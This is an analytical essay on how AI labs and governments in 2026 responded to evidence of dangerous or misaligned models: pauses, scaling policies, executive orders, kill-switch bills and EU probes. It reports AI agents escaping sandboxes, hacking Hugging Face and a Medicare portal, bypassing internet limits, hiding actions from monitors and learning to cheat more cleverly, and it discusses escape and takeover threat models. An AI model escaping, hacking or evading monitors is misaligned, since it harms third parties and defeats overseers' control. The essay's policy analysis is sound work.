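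Leaving the decision to the labs also concentrates power. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects a future in which one company or oligopoly controls the economy. Yet a handful of executives now decide how quickly to build systems that they fear people could not control. Voters can remove a government that misuses its power over AI, though perhaps only after several years, while most people have no comparable power over a lab.

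### Whether labs need to be told

In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), the journalist Frank Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as though someone else ran OpenAI. Sacks made the same point in September. Labs have acted without a law requiring them to. Anthropic has postponed a training run, and OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost".

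However, labs seem to do less on their own than they would accept as a rule for everyone. Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, though he says the company may lengthen it. The gap is what we would expect if his argument is right, but a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much might do the same. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also reports a Washington Post finding that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

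Other labs may not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A law could slow a lab like this even if its leaders thought the danger was exaggerated.

The claim that only governments can slow the frontier is still too strong. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement among companies, or enforcement by an American state, might be enough for some of its designs. But with more labs near the frontier, it is more likely that at least one will refuse to join an agreement, which strengthens the case for a law.

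A law also needs a government willing and quick enough to pass it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Five months later, Amodei asked those institutions to regulate a technology he expects to change greatly within a year.

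## What labs have done on finding misaligned behaviour

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety group Redwood Research, published an essay titled *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He thought a lab might do neither, even in an extreme case where it relied on AI for nearly all its research and caught the AI trying to break out of its data centre.

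In Shlegeris's thought experiment, to which he assigned no probability, some of the staff would want to shut the AI down. Others would say that one incident proves little because models do strange things for many reasons, and that stopping would let a competitor take the lead. Engineers could train the AI not to repeat the attempt, but nobody could then tell whether it had given up its aim or learned to hide it.

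His colleague Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted possible futures by how determined people are to prevent an AI takeover and how much time that gives researchers. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives them ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with limited compute inside a lab, and in Plan E hardly anyone tries. Greenblatt estimated the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He thought people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, which depend on the labs' staff and leaders.

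### Holding back Mythos

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. It did so because it judged the model too good at hacking to sell openly, not because the model had misbehaved. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

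Anthropic did not release Fable 5 to the public until 9 June. Mowshowitz's *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* describes it as the version of Mythos that Anthropic believed it could safely distribute. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

This was the longest delay of the year, but it applied only to customers. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview in March. The company gave up sales and let competitors catch up in the market, but it kept using the model to help build its successors.

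### What OpenAI stopped

The Hugging Face break-in was closer to what Shlegeris had imagined. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

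OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for doing tasks well. On 18 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and it gave no start date. Researchers were using smaller runs to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

The August slowdown was a response to a dangerous capability as well as to misalignment. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI says had no part in the break-in. The company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the slowdown either concern would have caused alone.

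OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how long the delays were. It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. Some of the added computing is therefore for a precaution that OpenAI could have taken earlier.

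Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause a model's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September, a research model meant to work offline gained limited internet access. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

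OpenAI responded more broadly this time, pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and blocking them from using tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, according to an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the pause would probably also delay the company's next model, GPT-6.1.

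*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training a model that had bypassed its internet restrictions, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This is the best evidence against Shlegeris's view, but a research model is much easier to abandon than one that serves customers or does most of a lab's research, which is the case Shlegeris described.

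Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was safe to restart training. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

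Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees the company's safety practices, considers the July incident more serious than OpenAI's short pauses suggest. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Speaking only for himself, he thinks the industry should probably slow down now.

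Christiano also doubts that penalising models for cheating will solve the problem, because some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead. OpenAI plans more training to discourage unsafe behaviour, along with stronger barriers and monitoring. If the extra training taught models to hide such behaviour, the company would be relying on the barriers and monitoring. In September a model got past the barriers, and the monitoring raised an alert but did not stop the model.

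### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei says no particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay to pretraining. Mynavi News reports that the company also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters that few employees can access. It is also reviewing its pretraining data and the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, since flaws in either can cause a model to behave badly.

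Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks would be almost half its lead. The real loss is probably smaller, because its researchers can still improve existing models and run smaller experiments while they wait. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors.

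The delay is shorter than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C, but Anthropic is putting far more people on the problem than the small team in Plan D. The delay could still reach Plan C's range if Anthropic postponed the run again in January.

Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It had released Fable 5.2 before the pause. The company also waits 14 days before a new model does capability research, which is a smaller sacrifice than pausing releases. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, which is exempt, so an outsider could not tell whether it had kept the rule.

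Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions. That leaves open how Anthropic would behave if it were behind, and it made both of its big delays while at or near the front.

### The autumn releases and the capability trend

Even so, the labs kept releasing better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google says the last of its four Gemini 4 models ranks first on an index of coding agents.

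Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index hasn't slowed either. Epoch AI reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with the labs' greater use of reinforcement learning. The leading model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 154. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

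That is a gain of 20 points in a little under a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is also 20 points. Epoch AI recalculates scores as it adds results, so comparisons between scores published a year apart are approximate.

The pauses could easily have slowed progress without showing up in the index. The table gives the most that each delay would have taken off the best score, assuming a trend of 14 points a year and no progress during the delay.

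| Delay | Length | Largest effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's pause in training, September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 points, in public models only |

Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone was almost 7 points wide, so the index could not have detected any of these delays. It is also too early to see the effect of Anthropic's current delay, which will mainly affect models released in 2027.

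On 17 November, less than seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. If the September pause set OpenAI back against competitors, as the company says, it recovered quickly. Other labs might conclude that they could pause for a week or two without falling behind for long, but they would learn little about the effects of a six-month pause.

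### Written promises to stop

The labs had written down in advance when they would stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

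In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause. Under the new policy it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In June Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep.

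Anthropic weakened its written promise in February, but by October it was slowing down anyway, having postponed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The text of the policy was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that nobody could do so safely, a promise that depends only on the company's own opinion.

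OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) softened this, committing the company to "halt further development" only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

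Astra was the first test of that clause. During August, OpenAI let some of Astra's training and evaluation continue in environments that met its stricter security rules and kept much of the rest on hold. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level, and described the safeguards needed for release. The clause probably made OpenAI more careful. But the company wrote the standard, decided when it had met it, and announced partway through that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the old framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

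Another OpenAI clause, on AI that improves itself, could matter more by 2030. A model reaches the critical level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it cuts the time needed for a major advance to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. METR estimated Anthropic's pace this autumn at only about twice the earlier rate. A lab could therefore speed up much more before it had to halt under OpenAI's numerical test.

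In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model approached a critical capability before the right protections were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That September it extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. Google DeepMind is not known to have paused training under the framework.

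All three companies have thus planned for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the other developer.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, because a lab prevents much less harm by withholding a dangerous model when one is already on sale elsewhere. But one lab's use of its clause can also give other labs grounds to use theirs. Suppose one lab drops a safeguard that takes 20% of its compute, and a second lab responds by halving its own version. A third lab can now point to two rivals with weaker protection, and the first has no reason to restore what it dropped. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger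 than the less careful developer's slows this process, but the other labs still measure themselves against the least careful one.

The clauses also work badly for misalignment. When a rival's model helps people hack, a lab's own restraint becomes less useful because criminals can use the rival's model instead. But a lab's misaligned model is no safer because a rival has one too, and the rival's model is a second system that might escape.

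### What has moved the labs

OpenAI stopped training when a model got past a barrier that the company had relied on. Such a failure is hard to dispute, and engineers can repair the barrier and test it before they restart. OpenAI's July incident also harmed an outside company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Evidence about a model's goals is harder to act on, because no repair is sure to fix the problem and no test shows conclusively that it has gone.

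Labs have responded more strongly to evidence of dangerous capability than to evidence of misalignment, at least when deciding on releases. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. A lab that holds back a product can still use it for research, so it gives up less of its technical lead.

Faster progress seems to have changed lab leaders' views more than their schedules. Amodei cites it as a reason for wanting to slow down, and Altman said in September that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

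Stopping will also set a lab back further as AI does more of the research. Suppose a lab withdraws a suspect model for ten weeks and its researchers have to work without AI. If AI had doubled their pace, they lose the progress they could make in ten weeks without it, and if AI had made them five times as fast, they lose forty weeks' worth. The lab could reduce the loss by going back to an older model, but if it had trained both models in much the same way, it would have to check whether the older one had the same fault.

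## What governments have done about the same evidence

No government is known to have delayed a training run in 2026. The United States held back two releases in June, and since August the European Union has had the power to take a dangerous model off its market. Almost all other government action only helped people learn more about the models.

### Thirty days' notice

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models. He had cancelled a ceremony for an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday (2026).

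The final text, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a staged review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, uses a classified test to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise the government to require a licence for developing or releasing any model.

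The review can therefore delay a release if the lab agrees, but it can't delay training. It may not make releases less frequent either. R&D World (2026) reports that the 30-day figure replaced an earlier one of 90 days, and that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases has been 49 days this year, compared with about 170 in 2023. If a lab finishes a model every 49 days and holds each one back for 30 days of review, customers get every model a month late but still get a new one every 49 days. The lab can also use each model internally during the review.

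The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that deceived its developers but hacked no better than its predecessors would not qualify. Amodei wanted compulsory tests that covered other dangers too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had the opposite worry, that the NSA's director could use such broad discretion against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic.

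Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without Anthropic's consent. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that the same standard would stop new releases at every frontier lab.

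The government lifted the controls in return for promises about later models. Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for "future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Labs now have reason to fear a compulsory order if they decline a voluntary review.

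OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

### A test the public cannot see

The White House had no plans to publish the detailed framework for these reviews, and only the companies that chose to take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman mentioned it.

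In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later refused to hand over key documents.

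Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no real safety standard to hide. On this view, the reviews mainly give officials early notice of new hacking abilities, which they would reasonably want to keep private. The June order, which is mostly about cyber defence, fits this view. Officials also have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a lab could train a model on them. But the labs taking part already know the framework, so withholding all of it mostly keeps the public from learning what officials do when a model worries them.

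The government's civilian testers have also become less open. In the autumn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred name for AI. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. The centre gets $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and less than Anthropic's sales in an hour and a half at its third-quarter rate.

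### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September goes further than the June order because it covers models still in training. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's companies and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. According to CNA, the White House and the companies set dates for them on 3 December.

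| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
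| Outside auditor | Judge independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

None of these layers requires a company to stop a training run, whatever its monitoring finds. Business Standard reports that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, so one lab's auditor could pass a model that another's would fail. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply.

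The accord may most affect the labs that have shown the least interest in outside scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators. But according to Deccan Herald, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed by the end of June to share its models with the government for testing. Meta has now promised to hire an auditor who will examine its models during training.

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump's Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring, so the report is due around 1 February. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that putting security officials in charge makes model safety look like a matter for secrecy and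 executive discretion.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under existing law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began in the summer. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models, Axios reported.

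So far the inquiry can only gather information, but the FTC has other powers, including forcing a company to delete its models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. The FTC would have a strong case against a lab that had misled customers about its safeguards, but it would find it much harder to use consumer law to stop a dangerous training run that a lab had been truthful about.

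On 1 July the same agency also voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

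According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after finding that a serious incident had happened, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The secretary could then order the company to limit access, cut the system's computing power or disable one ability before resorting to a complete shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

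The bill would cover few models that labs keep for internal use. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company sells access to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from the technology. By that description, it might not have covered the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, even though the break-in prompted the bill.

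The bill's $100 million cost threshold could fail to cover some of the same efficiently trained frontier models that a threshold in operations would miss. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed during training, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below California's threshold of 10^26.

A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If an order covered the model that earned most of that money, the company could lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also thinks companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing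 to be safer. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill answers these questions at least in outline, though officials would have to judge whether a model had pursued a goal its developer never intended.

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with disclosure. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also make labs disclose how they use AI to build AI and submit to audits of that use. Obernolte has not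 agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would let officials learn about recursive self-improvement much earlier but would not make a lab wait.

The Casar–Sanders bill against uncontrollable AI is the only one of these aimed at stopping development, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Kill Switch Act will still have a Republican advocate in the new House in Moran, one of three co-chairs of a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. But the Democrats have not settled who will write AI legislation. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

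Congress may act sooner against Chinese developers than against American ones. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

### State laws

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A review at release would come too late for those models, although the state has to rely on the lab's own assessment of them.

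New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives labs 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden labs to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Under these laws, neither state can stop a release or a training run, but both can fine a lab that hides an incident.

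Even these laws could face a federal challenge. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named both as possible targets of Trump's December 2025 order against "onerous" state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states. In May, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to give notice. But the midterms strengthened the states that want to regulate. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

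### Europe, Australia and Britain

The European Union has stronger legal powers than any of these American authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales.

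The Commission is planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officials want to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the labs have changed their risk assessments since. The Commission sent each company two sets of questions and had received their answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

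Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model still in testing. A Commission official replied that the law applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission can also argue that careless testing could itself break the law, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale. If the courts accept either argument, the Commission could punish a lab for an accident during research. That would give labs a reason to test more carefully, but the Commission still couldn't order an American lab to postpone a training run.

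In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Less than a year earlier, it had dropped plans for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI in favour of relying on existing laws. A duty to report incidents would not have prevented the breach, but it might have alerted officials in June.

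On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He will chair a new cabinet committee on the subject. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill, but Burnham wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter. Until Parliament passes a law, Britain's main contribution is testing. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models with the labs' cooperation and publishes some of the results, but it cannot block a release.

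### How long each response took

Governments acted fastest when they could use a power they already had. The United States, for example, imposed export controls within three days of Fable 5's launch. Governments took months when they had to create a new power or negotiate a commitment.

| Evidence | Response | Time taken | What the response could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reveals Mythos's hacking ability, 7 April | US order on voluntary reviews, 2 June | 8 weeks | A release, if the lab agrees |
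| Researchers bypass Fable 5's safeguards, 9–12 June | US export controls, 12 June | 3 days at most | Access to the model |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | Australia plans tougher rules, by November | About 3 months to learn of it, then up to 2 more | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, disclosed 21 July | OpenAI restricts its research clusters | Immediate | Training |
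| Same | AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | 2 days to introduce; not law in December | Use of a model already on sale |
| Same, and later incidents | White House accord, 29 September | 10 weeks after disclosure | Nothing |
| Same, and later incidents | EU requests for information, October | At least 10 weeks after disclosure | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September | OpenAI stops the run, then pauses other training | 2½ hours to stop the run | Training |

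The comparison makes the labs look a little better than they deserve. OpenAI could stop its own computers without asking anyone, whereas a government has to find out what happened and show that it has the authority to act. The European Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, because they took effect 12 days later. Labs also had more chance to prevent these incidents.

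Laws take longer to pass than a lab takes to act, but they should also last longer. OpenAI could end its September pause whenever it chose, while a legal duty to report incidents applies until a legislature repeals it. The export controls, however, lasted 18 days before the government ended them with a private letter.

### More inspection alongside faster building

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution. Klare is right about inspection, since the administration was mostly removing rules in 2025 and a year later was asking to see models before their release. But the memorandum also directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. Most of the testing it requires is what any army would want before relying on a new weapon.

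Inspection has therefore increased while building has sped up, and officials have imposed restraint only in particular cases. They delayed products they thought would help hackers, but they did not ask any lab to train its next model more slowly. Trump refused to do so when the labs' own leaders raised the idea.

Inspection can help a lab sell its models. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and strengthen America's leadership in AI. Official approval might reassure a nervous bank or hospital, although the June order provides only for a test of hacking ability.

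Inspectors' findings could still lead to restraint later. If the FTC or the European Commission established that a lab had ignored warning signs in its own tests, legislators would have a much stronger case for letting officials stop a training run. The secret American reviews are less likely to have that effect, because voters and most members of Congress may never learn the results.

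## How much room one country has to slow down alone

Amodei thinks that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting China overtake them. David Sacks has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. They roughly agree on the size of the lead but disagree about whether the United States can use any of it to slow down. Whether it can depends partly on whether Chinese labs would keep up their pace if American labs slowed down.

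### Measuring the lead

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index and the models' release dates.

The measured gap between Chinese and US models depends a good deal on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to compare the frontier with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, than on Epoch AI's, which accounts for each test's difficulty.

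Chinese models also tend to do worse on questions their developers could not have seen. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally tailoring their models to the tests. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a larger gap in private tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

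Two other estimates cover only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were catching up, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from November, covers only hacking ability.

| Source | What the estimate compares | American lead |
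|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Scores on Epoch AI's index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
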